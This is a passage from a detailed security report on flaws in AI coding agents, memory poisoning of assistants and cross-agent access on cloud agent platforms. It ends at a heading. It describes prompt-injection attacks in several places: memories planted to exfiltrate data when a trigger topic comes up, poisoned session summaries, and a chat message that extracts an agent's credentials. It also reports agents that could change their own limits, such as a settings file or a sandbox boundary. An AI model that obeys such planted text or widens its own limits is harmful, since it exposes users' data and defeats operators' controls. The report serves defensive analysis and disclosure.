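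OpenAI published the advisory for CVE-2025-59532 on 19 September 2025 and thanked Tzanko Matev of Codetracer for reporting the flaw. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, keeps a copy of the advisory as *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025). The flaw affected versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, and OpenAI fixed it in 0.39.0. Users of the Codex extension for code editors needed version 0.4.12. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* lists the advisory's severity score of 8.6 (high) but none from NVD itself.

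Codex now bases the boundary on the folder where the developer started the session, and checks that boundary. This is a strong fix because the software no longer has to determine whether the model's proposal is reasonable.

OpenAI keeps the same separation in a newer feature that lets a second model approve requests in the developer's place. According to OpenAI, the reviewing model cannot enlarge the writable area or weaken the protections on certain folders. It might still approve a harmful action, but the same limits would apply to the next action.

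### Cursor: allowed commands in a changed environment

Cursor's agent has a mode in which it runs allowlisted commands without asking. What a command does depends partly on its environment, a set of named values that programs read when they start, such as one that sets the language of a program's messages.

Researchers at Pillar Security disclosed CVE-2026-22708 on 14 January 2026, according to a Docker blog post. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* states that some built-in shell commands could run without being on the allowlist and without the user's approval. An attacker who influenced the agent could use them to change the environment and thereby alter how commands the user trusted behaved.

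Cursor's check relied on two false assumptions: that the list covered everything the agent could run, and that a command would stay as safe as it was when the user allowed it. Asking the user might not have helped at the second stage, because the command on the screen would have looked ordinary.

The flaw affected every version until Cursor fixed it in 2.3. NVD's entry does not describe the fix. Cursor's advisory rates the severity at 7.2 (high), while CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708*, from Croatia's national response team, lists 9.8 (critical) on an older version of the CVSS scale. Much of the gap comes from different judgements about how difficult the attack is. Cursor also took into account that nobody had reported an exploit. CISA's assessment on the day of disclosure, in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708*, likewise listed no exploitation.

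Cursor had already fixed the allowlist at least twice. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* covers a flaw fixed in version 1.3, and HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* covers one fixed in version 2.0. Both flaws arose because Cursor judged commands by their wording, as OpenClaw's policy did. In a reply quoted in HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), Cursor recommended its macOS sandbox and said it was working on Linux and Windows versions.

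### The missing check

All three products enforced a limit that depended on something the agent could influence. In Copilot it was a settings file, in Codex the folder the model had named, and in Cursor the environment in which commands ran. None checked whether the developer or the agent had set the value. Amazon's Strands tools had a similar flaw because they let the model fill in security settings that the operator should have controlled.

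The similarity between these flaws does not show in their weakness labels. Microsoft filed the Copilot flaw under CWE-77, command injection, and the Codex advisory uses CWE-20, improper input validation. Cursor's advisory has six labels, of which CWE-15, external control of a system or configuration setting, comes closest to the shared cause. For another Copilot flaw, published in November 2025, stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) lists CWE-1426, improper validation of output from generative AI. That label would suit the Codex flaw well, but it does not indicate that the output had set a security boundary.

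### Related advisories from 2026

Claude Code had a closely related flaw, CVE-2026-25725 (severity 7.7, high), which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.2. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) explains that the sandbox did not protect one of the product's settings files if it was missing when the session began. Code inside the sandbox could create the file, and its contents would take effect outside the sandbox after a restart. Anthropic had evidently recognised the danger, since the sandbox did protect a neighbouring settings file.

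AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), published on 2 June, reports that a missing check let the file-writing tool in Amazon's code editor Kiro change files that determine what the editor runs automatically. Tenable's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) gives the severity as 8.8 (high), and Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.11. In July, Kodem Security and Intezer reported that Kiro could rewrite its own MCP settings without asking the user. Amazon has fixed that problem too, according to Smith's *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution*.

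In other cases, the unsafe settings came with the project. Check Point Research disclosed two such vulnerabilities in Claude Code in February 2026. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how Claude Code acted on a downloaded project's settings before the developer could object. One, with a severity score of 8.7, allowed commands to run. The other, scored at 5.3, could send the developer's login tokens to an attacker. Anthropic fixed them in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65.

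Google's Gemini CLI had a similar flaw. When it ran without a person present, for example to review code that strangers had submitted, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded the settings inside. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. According to the same advisory, Gemini CLI also ignored the finer restrictions in the user's allowlist when running in the mode that skips approvals.

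Google fixed both in version 0.39.1, according to Aikido, a security company. Gemini CLI now loads a folder's settings only after someone marks the folder as trusted. Automated jobs that relied on the old behaviour will not load their project settings until their owners update the jobs, according to the advisory text in Miggo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) provides a definition that helps separate these cases. It limits the term "LLM-in-the-loop" to vulnerabilities that a model's own action triggers, such as choosing a tool or supplying its inputs. Only 41 of the 2,888 AI software vulnerabilities in the paper's dataset met this definition.

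The Copilot, Codex and Cursor flaws belong to this family because the model had to request an edit or a command. The flaws in how Claude Code and Gemini CLI loaded project settings do not, because harmful settings could take effect before the model did anything. They are better treated as related flaws, since the limit again came from a source that the product should not have trusted, in this case the project's author rather than the agent.

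### One family or two?

The Cursor flaw is the hardest to classify because the effect of the allowlisted commands changed while the user's allowlist stayed the same. Copilot, by contrast, could change the rules themselves.

That difference is a good reason to recognise two families. Making the settings file read-only would have prevented the Copilot flaw but not the Cursor one. To find the first kind of flaw, testers would check where a product stores its limits and whether the agent can write there. To find the second, they would have to work out what each allowed command depends on, which is a much longer list.

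On this view, Cursor's flaw belongs with OpenClaw's command policy, since in both products the user approved one action and the computer carried out another. Two other findings involve the same mismatch, and neither required the agent to alter a limit first. In September 2026, HiddenLayer reported that Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, left environment values out of its permission check (CVE-2026-87987). Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes research by the security company Wiz in which several assistants' approval boxes showed a harmless file name while the edit would change a sensitive file. Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed that flaw, and Anthropic disputed the finding about Claude Code.

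The argument for a single family is that an earlier action by the Cursor agent changed what a later approval meant, as an earlier edit did in Copilot. Mistral Vibe's check, by contrast, overlooked part of the command it was checking. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's report also groups Cursor with Codex as cases in which containment was used to defeat itself.

The Codex flaw supports this broader view. Codex had no writable settings file either, so a family defined by such files would include Copilot but exclude Codex, even though their flaws share an obvious cause. Defining the family as limits that depend on something the agent can influence covers Copilot, Codex and Cursor. The gap that let unlisted commands run is a separate mistake that belongs with OpenClaw's.

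The broader definition is hard to enforce because commands depend on files as well as on their environment, and a coding agent's job is to change files. A vendor can lock a settings file or calculate a boundary without input from the model, but it cannot lock everything an allowed command relies on and still have a useful agent. For allowlists, the more dependable fix is a sandbox that limits the damage any command can do, provided the agent cannot change the sandbox's boundary.

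## Assistants with memory: false entries that outlast a session

The coding agents could change settings that later limited them. Memory creates a similar vulnerability, because an agent writes to it in one session and relies on it in the next. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false facts or instructions in what an agent stores and reuses. In the cases below, text from a web page, a link or an installation script could return in later sessions as if it reflected the user's wishes.

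### How an assistant remembers

Suppose the inbox assistant saves a note that invoices go to a certain colleague. Something has to decide that the note is worth saving. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways this can happen, which they call write channels:

- **Explicit instruction.** Someone tells the assistant to remember something, and it stores exactly that.
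- **Standing policy.** The developer's instructions tell the model to save useful information, and the model judges what qualifies.
- **Compaction.** When the context fills up or the session ends, the model condenses the conversation and the software saves the summary.
- **Experience turned into procedure.** After completing a task, the agent writes down the steps so that it can reuse them.

In the last three, the model decides what to keep. The first is less safe than it sounds, because the instruction may come from a document the assistant is reading rather than from the user.

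Products store memory entries in different places. OpenAI keeps a list for each ChatGPT user, Claude Code uses text files on the developer's computer, Amazon Bedrock Agents stores session summaries in Amazon's cloud, and other products use a database. Some products load all entries into the model's context at the start of a session, often beside the developer's instructions, while others search for entries that match the user's question.

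### What persistence adds to prompt injection

An ordinary injection works only while the hostile text is in the context, but one stored in memory can take effect in a later session. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, built a simulated email assistant and sent it one hostile email, which planted an instruction in its memory. The instruction stayed inactive until the user raised a sensitive subject such as tax or health, when the assistant emailed the user's details to the attacker. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still worked in 80% to 100% of tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory.

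Those rates apply to a determined attacker, because an automated search had refined each email against a copy of the assistant. They also come from only 20 test cases for each type of memory. But they show that a test that ends with the first session could miss the harm entirely.

An attacker also needs to succeed only once. The stored entry then exposes every later session that loads it, until someone deletes it.

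The record of where the text came from is often lost as well. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a hostile web page and saves a note about it in its own words. Weeks later, the note looks like the agent's own work. The EchoLeak email also sat in a mailbox, but Copilot retrieved it as an email from outside. Piet and colleagues point out that many products return memories through the developer's standing instructions, and that models are trained to give those instructions more weight than tool output. Defences that screen web pages and emails may never check the text again after it is saved.

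### ChatGPT: the leak closed, the write left open

Johann Rehberger, one of the researchers who found the Copilot settings flaw, tested ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI introduced it. *ChatGPT*, a May 2024 post on his blog Embrace The Red, explains that the model saves an entry by calling a memory tool, and that the software adds saved entries to the model's instructions in later chats. Memory was on by default.

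Rehberger found that a linked Google document or an uploaded image could make ChatGPT save false memories. Web pages worked less reliably, apparently because OpenAI had already made the model more resistant to instructions in them. ChatGPT notified the user only after it had updated its memory. It did not check that the user wanted the entry before letting outside text trigger the memory tool.

OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue", not a security vulnerability. In June, Rehberger reported a more serious demonstration, in which a planted memory made ChatGPT send the user's later conversations to an outside server. The data left through an image address, as in EchoLeak.

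OpenAI had introduced a check on such addresses in December 2023, but only in the web version. The newer Mac and Android apps shipped without it. OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, with version 1.2024.247. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a website or document could still write memories after that. As with the fixes Willison described, OpenAI blocked only the route for sending data out. This stopped the theft Rehberger had demonstrated, but a false memory could still distort ChatGPT's answers.

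Later work suggests that malicious writes to memory remained hard to prevent. OpenAI assigned browsing to a separate model without access to the user's memories, which should have kept hostile pages away from the memory tool. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that the browsing model's answer could pass a page's instructions on to ChatGPT. OpenAI had not deployed a solution when Tenable published the advisory. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a file that the user shared with ChatGPT planted lasting instructions in its memory. Both companies sell security products, but their different methods produced results similar to Rehberger's.

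### Claude Code: memory files that any program could edit

In the ChatGPT attacks, the model wrote the false entry, whereas in Cisco's 2026 demonstration against Claude Code, an ordinary program wrote it. Claude Code keeps its memories in text files in the user's home folder. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

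Cisco's researchers asked Claude Code to set up a project they had prepared. Claude offered to install the software packages the project needed, and the user approved. The installation ran a script that rewrote the memory files of every project on the computer and changed a setting so that extra text accompanied each request the user made. The false entries survived a restart and applied to unrelated projects.

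When the researchers then asked where to store a secret access key, Claude recommended putting it in the project's source code and gave no warning. A developer who followed that advice could expose the key to anyone who saw the code.

Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. The change gives a false entry less authority over the model, but a script can still write one. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the computer and any script that runs under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

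That position is defensible, because a hostile script with the user's permissions can already steal files or install malware without Claude's help. But poisoned memory adds to the harm, because the false entries would remain after the project was deleted and would affect code the developer had not yet written. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* calls Anthropic's change the right fix for this attack path and argues that other tools may rely too readily on stored memories. Its author worked on the Cisco research, so it is not an outside assessment.

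### Amazon Bedrock Agents: instructions in a summary

Amazon Bedrock Agents is a service for building agents in Amazon's cloud. If the developer turns on memory, a model summarises each session when it ends, and the software adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

*When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on the summary that an assistant saves from a session. The team built a travel assistant with Amazon's default templates, and a user asked it to read a web page the researchers had prepared. The assistant answered normally, but the summarising model also received the page's text, and instructions hidden there led it to include those instructions in the summary. In later sessions, the assistant followed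 them and sent the user's conversations to the researchers' server.

The user could not have noticed the write because it happened after the conversation ended. The summarization step should have treated the web page as outside material, and the software should have checked the summary for instructions the user never gave.

No repair followed, because neither Unit 42 nor Amazon regarded the attack as a flaw in Bedrock. Unit 42 attributes it to the general problem of prompt injection. Amazon said that developers could easily reduce the risk by turning on the prompt-attack policy in Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filter. Unit 42 ran its test with Guardrails off, so the result shows what could happen to a developer who turned on memory without the filter, but not how well the filter would work.

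### Companies that planted recommendations

These three cases were demonstrations by researchers. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported attempts outside the laboratory. Its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts meant to plant favourable entries in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses sold security products.

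The prompts were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with instructions already filled in to summarise the page, then remember the company as a trusted source or favour it in future. Some prompts also included whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that their makers advertised as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

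The count includes attempts whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot. It does not report how many users clicked or how many memories changed. The sample came from email, so it is also weak evidence of how common such buttons are on websites.

The finding still matters when choosing a fix, because a planted recommendation does harm without sending any data out, so a fix like OpenAI's in 2024 would not stop it. The recommendation can bias an answer, perhaps months later, to someone choosing a supplier or asking about a medicine. The buttons also exploited the mistake behind SearchLeak, in which an assistant treats text from a link as the user's own request. If the assistant asked before saving such an entry, the user could refuse.

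### Measuring how often poisoning works

In a June 2026 study, Dash and colleagues looked for the causes of memory poisoning before measuring it, and identified nine structural vulnerabilities. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or track which source a statement came from. Another two are in the developer's instructions, which often give vague rules about what to save and don't tell the model to treat outside material differently in a summary.

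The other five are in the surrounding software. It puts text from every source into one context, lets outside text influence when compaction happens, and stores entries without checking them. It also saves new procedures without inspecting them, and some agents then refine a poisoned procedure each time they use it.

The researchers derived six classes of attack from these weaknesses and built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases. In each case, an agent carries out an ordinary task that involves hostile text. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which a second model finds the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, in the agent's memory. The agent then receives a related question in a new session. The retrieval success rate is the share of stored planted entries that the agent's response reflects.

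In the tests, OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source agent, ran the same model with default settings. The table gives the share of attacks that each agent stored, then the share of stored entries that influenced the later session.

| Attack class | What the agent stores | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Something outside text orders it to remember | 18.3%, 44.2% | 42.7%, 86.3% |
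| Conditional command | The same, once the user gives an ordinary reply | 67.9%, 13.8% | 76.0%, 92.8% |
| Compaction poisoning | A claim that seems important through repetition | 45.1%, 11.3% | 85.2%, 69.9% |
| Fact injection | A false statement that resembles useful knowledge | 8.3%, 5.9% | 64.5%, 42.1% |
| False precedent | An invented record of a past success | 31.7%, 11.7% | 73.3%, 35.5% |
| Procedure insertion | A reusable procedure with a harmful step | Not applicable | 58.3%, 61.7% |

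The study's headline attack success rate of 50.46% is the average of two very different rates, 34.25% for OpenClaw and 66.67% for Hermes. It also measures only whether the false entry was written to memory. The average retrieval success rate was 41.05%. Multiplying the write and retrieval rates in each row of the table, then averaging the results for each agent, suggests that the whole attack worked in about 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

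Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in design. Hermes saves more freely, condenses its memory sooner, and loads it automatically at the start of each session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. The features that help Hermes with long tasks therefore also help an attacker.

Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so other models may give different results. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers supplied the hostile text in a labelled block instead of letting the agent fetch it, and a real product might handle the text differently.

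The researchers then tested four existing prompt-injection defences against the attacks. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of them and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. Another, DataFilter, caught 23% and raised false alarms on more than half of the harmless texts. PromptArmor caught 84.4% of attacks with recognisable signs of injection but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning did not help.

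Existing defences therefore only partly apply. They detect text that contains instructions, so they can miss a false company policy that contains none. A filter would need access to the real policy to recognise the false one, so Dash and colleagues recommend checking what an agent may store, and from whom, when it writes to memory.

### Removing a false entry

To delete a poisoned entry, an agent has to find it and leave the rest of its memory intact. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 310 cases across 24 configurations, which combined OpenClaw and Hermes with four memory systems and three models.

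Each case began with an ordinary task that exposed the agent to malicious content. If the content entered memory, the researchers made two copies of that memory. They gave one to an agent performing a later task, to see whether the entry caused real harm, such as sending data to an outside service. They used the other to test repair, by asking for a general cleanup without identifying the false entry.

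On average, the malicious content persisted in 84.2% of cases and led to harm in 50.3%. When an attack failed after a successful write, it was usually because the agent recalled the entry but did not follow it. In the repair test, agents removed or neutralised the false entry in 86.3% of poisoned cases. They kept all the harmless memories they needed to keep in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Checking only whether the false entry was gone would have greatly overstated how well repair worked.

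The results varied so much that the average doesn't reliably predict how any one product will perform. The memory system A-MEM had both the highest repair rate, 93.3% in one configuration with OpenClaw, and the lowest, 21.2% in one with Hermes. Each case ran only once per configuration. A model judged most outcomes and agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

OpenClaw also did much worse here than on MPBench. With its built-in memory, 41% to 59% of the attacks led to harm, depending on the model. The results on both benchmarks partly reflect the test setup. They used different models and attacks, and in some of Chen and colleagues' cases the malicious text arrived as a message in the user's own session.

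### Poisoned entries and honest mistakes

Chen and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a supplier's document that gives a payment instruction valid until 30 June. The agent saves the account details but not the date, and in July it pays an invoice into the wrong account. In their example an attacker wrote the instruction, but the agent would have saved the same entry and made the same payment if an honest supplier had written it.

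An investigator therefore cannot tell from the entry alone whether someone poisoned the memory or the agent made a mistake, because that depends on who wrote the original text and why. The distinction matters for the investigation, but the user needs protection from the payment in either case.

Agents can also create false permissions without an attacker. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers added an agent's log of its actions to the history a model used to write memories. The model produced 171 records of permission based only on the log, compared with 4 when the added text was neutral. It had misread entries about refused or escalated requests as approvals. The main harm was to ordinary work, as the rate of legitimate actions ended 14.3 percentage points below the control, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

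As one remedy, *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proposes that the software authorising an action should read all of the user's messages from the session, in order, instead of relying on a summary. This would prevent a false record of consent in a summary from authorising an action, though only within a single session.

### What a record of the source would settle

Louck argues that a product must record each entry's source when it writes the entry, and that any note based on outside text must inherit that text's untrusted status. Otherwise an attacker can hide the source by getting the agent to paraphrase the text, getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or planting several copies that look like independent confirmation. In Louck's design, an untrusted entry cannot cause a payment or another serious action unless two independent trusted sources support it or the user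 approves that specific action.

Louck checked the design with software that explored every state of a small model of it, with three memory entries and up to two sessions. Defences that judged an entry by its content, or by links that paraphrasing could break, failed in the small model. In tests on eight language models, attacks that hid their source succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences and never against Louck's design.

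The guarantee depends on correct labels, which the cases above show can be hard to get. A label would have helped with the Google document in ChatGPT and the web page in Bedrock, since both plainly came from outside. In Microsoft's cases, the text arrived in the box where the user types, so a simple labeling system would have marked it as the user's unless the product could distinguish text that came from a link. In Claude Code, the script ran with the user's permissions and edited the files directly, so it could probably have forged any label stored there.

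Louck also leaves some harm outside the guarantee. An untrusted entry may still influence an answer, as long as the product shows where the entry came from. A user could then at least see that a recommendation came from the company it praises.

Strict rules about sources can make an assistant much less useful. Piet and colleagues tested a rule that marked every memory entry from a session in which the assistant had read email, and stopped the assistant from sending anything in a session that involved the inbox or a marked entry. No attack succeeded, but the assistant could no longer read a message and reply to it without the user's intervention. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) tested Louck's design on a patient-records agent whose users shared a memory. The design removed 70.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved. SAFE-Mem's own method, which limited each user's entries to what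 that user had authority over, removed 2.0% and also prevented the harmful actions.

An entry can be unsafe to use even when its source is correct. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an organisation's old policy and its stricter replacement. Two systems returned both policies, one of them only after the researchers turned off its default filter, and agents followed the old policy in 43.1% of trials. A check on the source would have accepted either policy, because the organisation had written both.

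Telling the model to ignore outdated information only reduced the rate to 37.2%, because nothing in the context showed which policy was current. Filtering out revoked entries before the model saw them reduced the rate to zero, but that filter works only if the memory system has recorded the change. When the researchers supplied the new policy as ordinary text, three of the five systems never marked the old one as revoked. The supplier's payment instruction would cause the same problem, since the agent had already discarded the instruction's expiry date.

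## Cloud agent platforms: one agent's access to all the others

When Unit 42 poisoned a memory in Amazon Bedrock Agents, the harm stayed with the assistant that had read the hostile page. But on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, where companies run agents they have built themselves, an attacker who took over one agent that had the default permissions could also read and change the memories of the company's other agents. This was still true in June 2026.

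Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells AI agent security, published this finding on 8 October 2026 and named it AgentCorruption. It affected agents that shared an account (a customer's separate space at Amazon Web Services, or AWS) and a region (a group of data centres). In July, researchers had reported that someone who controlled one agent on a Google platform could take control of every other agent in the same project.

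### How a hosted agent gets its authority

Suppose a shop runs two cloud agents on AgentCore, one that answers customers' questions on its website and one that helps the finance staff pay suppliers. AgentCore runs each session in a microVM, a small virtual machine that isolates the agent's code from other code. But the customer-service agent still has to load earlier conversations, write logs and call other cloud services, and each service must check whether the agent has permission to make the request.

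Cloud platforms give the shop's agent a role, which is an identity with a list of permissions. This avoids putting a permanent password in the agent's code, where anyone who obtained the code would have the password too. A metadata service inside the virtual machine supplies temporary credentials for the role, and the agent's software attaches them to its requests. The receiving service checks that the credentials are valid and that the role permits the action, but like the mail server in the inbox example, it cannot determine who originated the request.

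Each permission specifies an action and the resources it covers. The customer-service agent needs permission to read a memory store, but only its own. If the permission has a wildcard (a symbol that matches everything) in place of that store's name, the agent can read every store in the account. It answers customers equally well either way, so the shop would not notice the mistake in ordinary use.

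### AgentCorruption

In *AgentCorruption*, Cornelißen (2026) describes how Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with Strands, Amazon's agent toolkit, and gave it a tool for making web requests. A single chat message made the agent disclose the temporary credentials for its role. This was direct prompt injection, so anyone who could chat with such an agent on a public website could have tried it.

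A tool for running commands exposed the credentials in the same way. Zenity blamed the platform rather than the tools because "anything that can generate outbound traffic" could reach the metadata service. Blocking that service in one tool would have helped only until a developer added another tool without the block.

The credentials also worked outside AgentCore, so the researchers could contact Amazon's services from their own computer, where no filter or approval step in the agent could stop them. This differs from the case of Hardy's compiler, which misused its authority for someone else but did not hand it over.

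How far they could go depended on the role. The default role covered AgentCore resources throughout the region, and according to Cornelißen it let the researchers:

- list the other agents and their memory stores
- download the other agents' software, including source code
- send requests to internal agents that the company had never meant to make public
- read private conversations from all users and sessions
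- change conversation histories and long-term memories, which would outlast the stolen credentials
- retrieve keys and other secrets for connected services

AgentCore's microVMs isolated the agents' code, but the default role gave each agent access to the others' data, so the researchers reached the other agents through Amazon's own services.

Access to internal agents could also give an attacker permissions that the stolen role lacked. The shop's finance agent would use its own payment permissions to carry out a request, even one from someone who had taken over the customer-service agent. The shop might not have prepared the finance agent for hostile users, since only employees were supposed to reach it. OpenClaw's developers made a similar assumption about local connections.

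### How much others have confirmed

Zenity has a commercial interest in the finding. It announced a security product for AgentCore on 2 December 2025 (Zenity, 2025), about three weeks before it first reported the problem to Amazon. But other sources support the main parts of its account.

Amazon warns in its documentation that any code or person inside the virtual machine can retrieve credentials, according to *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026).

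Before Zenity published, Unit 42 had publicly disclosed a role with excessive permissions that AgentCore's starter toolkit creates automatically for developers. *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026) reproduced and extended Unit 42's work for Mitigant, which sells simulated attacks for testing cloud security. The role's permissions closely resembled those Zenity described, although Torkura says they covered the whole account rather than one region.

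Torkura gave this role to one agent and used it to attack another. The attacking agent could send requests to the other agent, copy its software, and read and alter its memory. Besides the role, access to the memory required only its identifier, which AgentCore did not keep secret.

The role also allowed access to every code interpreter in the account. A code interpreter is an isolated environment where an agent runs code, and on AgentCore it has its own role. An attacker could therefore look for an interpreter with more permissions than the compromised agent, though there might not be one.

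Torkura's test began with an agent that was already malicious, so it supports Zenity's claim about how far an attacker could spread but not its claim that a chat message could start the attack.

Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no known attacks on real users. That is weak reassurance, because Torkura found that AWS's activity log records memory reads, memory writes and agent calls only if customers turn that logging on. Even then, the log does not show the text of a new memory entry, so an investigator could tell that someone had changed a memory but not what they had written.

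### What Amazon changed

Zenity reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the broad default role on 12 January 2026. According to the timeline Cornelißen reproduces, Amazon changed the metadata service first. From 14 February, newly deployed agents used a version that requires a session token before it releases credentials. This makes the service much harder to exploit through a simple web request, according to Spcnet.it.

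That change made the attack harder to start but did not change the role. On 25 February, Amazon told Zenity that it was working on the underlying cause. In April, it closed the report about credentials as "informative", the label Anthropic had used for the side panel in Claude for Chrome. Zenity checked the role again on 22 June, more than five months after reporting it, and found the same permissions.

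By 29 September, Amazon had narrowed the default role. Zenity found that an agent could no longer call other agents, read their private conversations or retrieve secrets from AWS Secrets Manager, where customers store passwords and keys. Amazon had also tightened other permissions. Zenity knows only that the change came after the June check.

Narrowing the default permissions was the more important repair, because it limits the damage however an attacker gets in. But it does not necessarily change roles that already exist in customers' accounts, so a company that deployed agents before the change should check what its roles allow.

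Amazon also changed its documentation. According to Torkura, Amazon now describes the automatically created roles as intended for development and testing, and tells users to replace the starter toolkit with a newer command-line tool. Amazon added the note about roles after Unit 42's disclosure, so customers who already had those roles in production had deployed them without that warning.

### Google's platform: one permission to edit

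On 13 July, *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a similar problem on Google's AI platform, apparently in Dialogflow CX, a service for building customer-service chatbots. Researchers needed only one edit permission to create a rogue agent that could take over every other agent in the same project. Google Cloud customers use projects to group their resources, much as AWS customers use accounts.

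This attack is harder to start than AgentCorruption because it requires permission to edit the shop's agent, which a stranger chatting with the agent would not have. The attacker would have to be someone the shop had trusted with that permission, or someone who had taken over such a person's account.

Even so, permission to edit one agent should not give someone control of the whole project. The shop might let a contractor revise the customer-service agent's answers without intending to give them access to the finance agent. The platform lacked a check to confine an edit's effects to the agent being edited.

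### How the attacker gets in, and how far the attack spreads

In AgentCorruption, the attacker could be a stranger in the chat, but needed a public agent with a suitable tool and a model that would follow the request. On Google's platform, the attacker needed existing permission as an editor. Stopping both would require a model that resists prompt injection and stricter control over editors, because each defense addresses only one of the attacks.

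In each case, a compromise of one agent could spread to the rest. In practice, Amazon separated agents only by account and region, and Google only by project, though a customer would reasonably treat each agent as a separate unit with its own users and data. Everything inside one of these boundaries was only as secure as the weakest agent there, which was a particular problem if one of the agents was open to the public.

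The cause of the spread is much clearer at Amazon, where Zenity and Torkura both traced it to a role with excessive permissions. The reach of Google's rogue agent is also consistent with a shared or overly permissive identity, but running the agents' code in the same place could expose them in the same way. The two findings show a similar effect, but the evidence for a common cause is weaker.

AgentCorruption is hard to put under a single label, partly because entry and spread are separate problems. "Prompt injection" describes how Zenity got in, but Torkura obtained much of the same access without injection by starting with a hostile agent. A stolen employee account or a malicious software package could also give an attacker that starting point, and the oversized role would be dangerous in each case.

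### Is an insecure default a vulnerability?

Amazon does not regard AgentCorruption as a vulnerability. A spokesperson told reporters that the research described "expected and documented" behaviour, according to Cornelißen. Amazon also stressed that agents cannot reach another account without explicit authorisation, according to Eswar. It advises customers to follow least privilege, giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent should also have no greater privileges than the people who use it.

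The role can reasonably be considered a configuration choice. Its permissions were visible, and customers could replace it with one of their own. No code malfunctioned, since Amazon's services allowed exactly what the role permitted. Amazon also cannot know which of a customer's agents should work together. The shop might want its customer-service agent to ask the finance agent about refunds, and a default that blocked such requests would stop a legitimate product from working until someone changed the setting.

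The boundary between accounts also held. A customer who needed strong separation could have put the finance agent in a different account, where the customer-service agent's role would not have reached it. Cloud providers commonly leave such decisions to customers, because only the customer knows which data is sensitive.

One argument for calling it a vulnerability is that Amazon wrote the default. A developer who accepts a role the platform created automatically has not really decided that a public chatbot should read the finance agent's conversations. The CVE Program's rule that insecure defaults should count as vulnerabilities supports this view, although Spcnet.it found no CVE number for AgentCorruption.

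The role also conflicted with Amazon's own advice. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September Amazon and the security training organisation SANS named default-deny as the proper control for agents. Under default-deny, an agent can do only what someone has explicitly allowed, whereas AgentCore's default role had allowed access to every other agent. David C recommends that models that handle other people's text have no more authority than their users. Under that rule, a public chatbot would have almost no authority, because anyone can use it.

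*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes coding errors in the same product family. These flaws in the AgentCore software kit could let attackers run commands in an agent's sandbox and reach AWS credentials. Spcnet.it notes that flaws in the starter toolkit received CVE numbers. A customer could lose credentials through either a coding error or AgentCorruption, but the vendor can correct a faulty line of code only in the case of a coding error.

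Amazon's position is persuasive for the metadata service, which has to give an agent credentials for its work, but much weaker for the default role. If Amazon expected that any code inside the virtual machine could obtain the credentials, it had a strong reason to limit what those credentials allowed. The later fix also suggests that a narrower default was already practical. Customers are responsible for roles they write or widen themselves, but the original default is better regarded as Amazon's vulnerability.

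At Google, responsibility is divided differently. The customer chooses who may edit an agent, so the customer would be partly responsible for an attack by a dishonest contractor. But the customer cannot make an informed choice if permission to edit one agent also gives control of the others, and only Google can fix that.

### Giving each agent its own role

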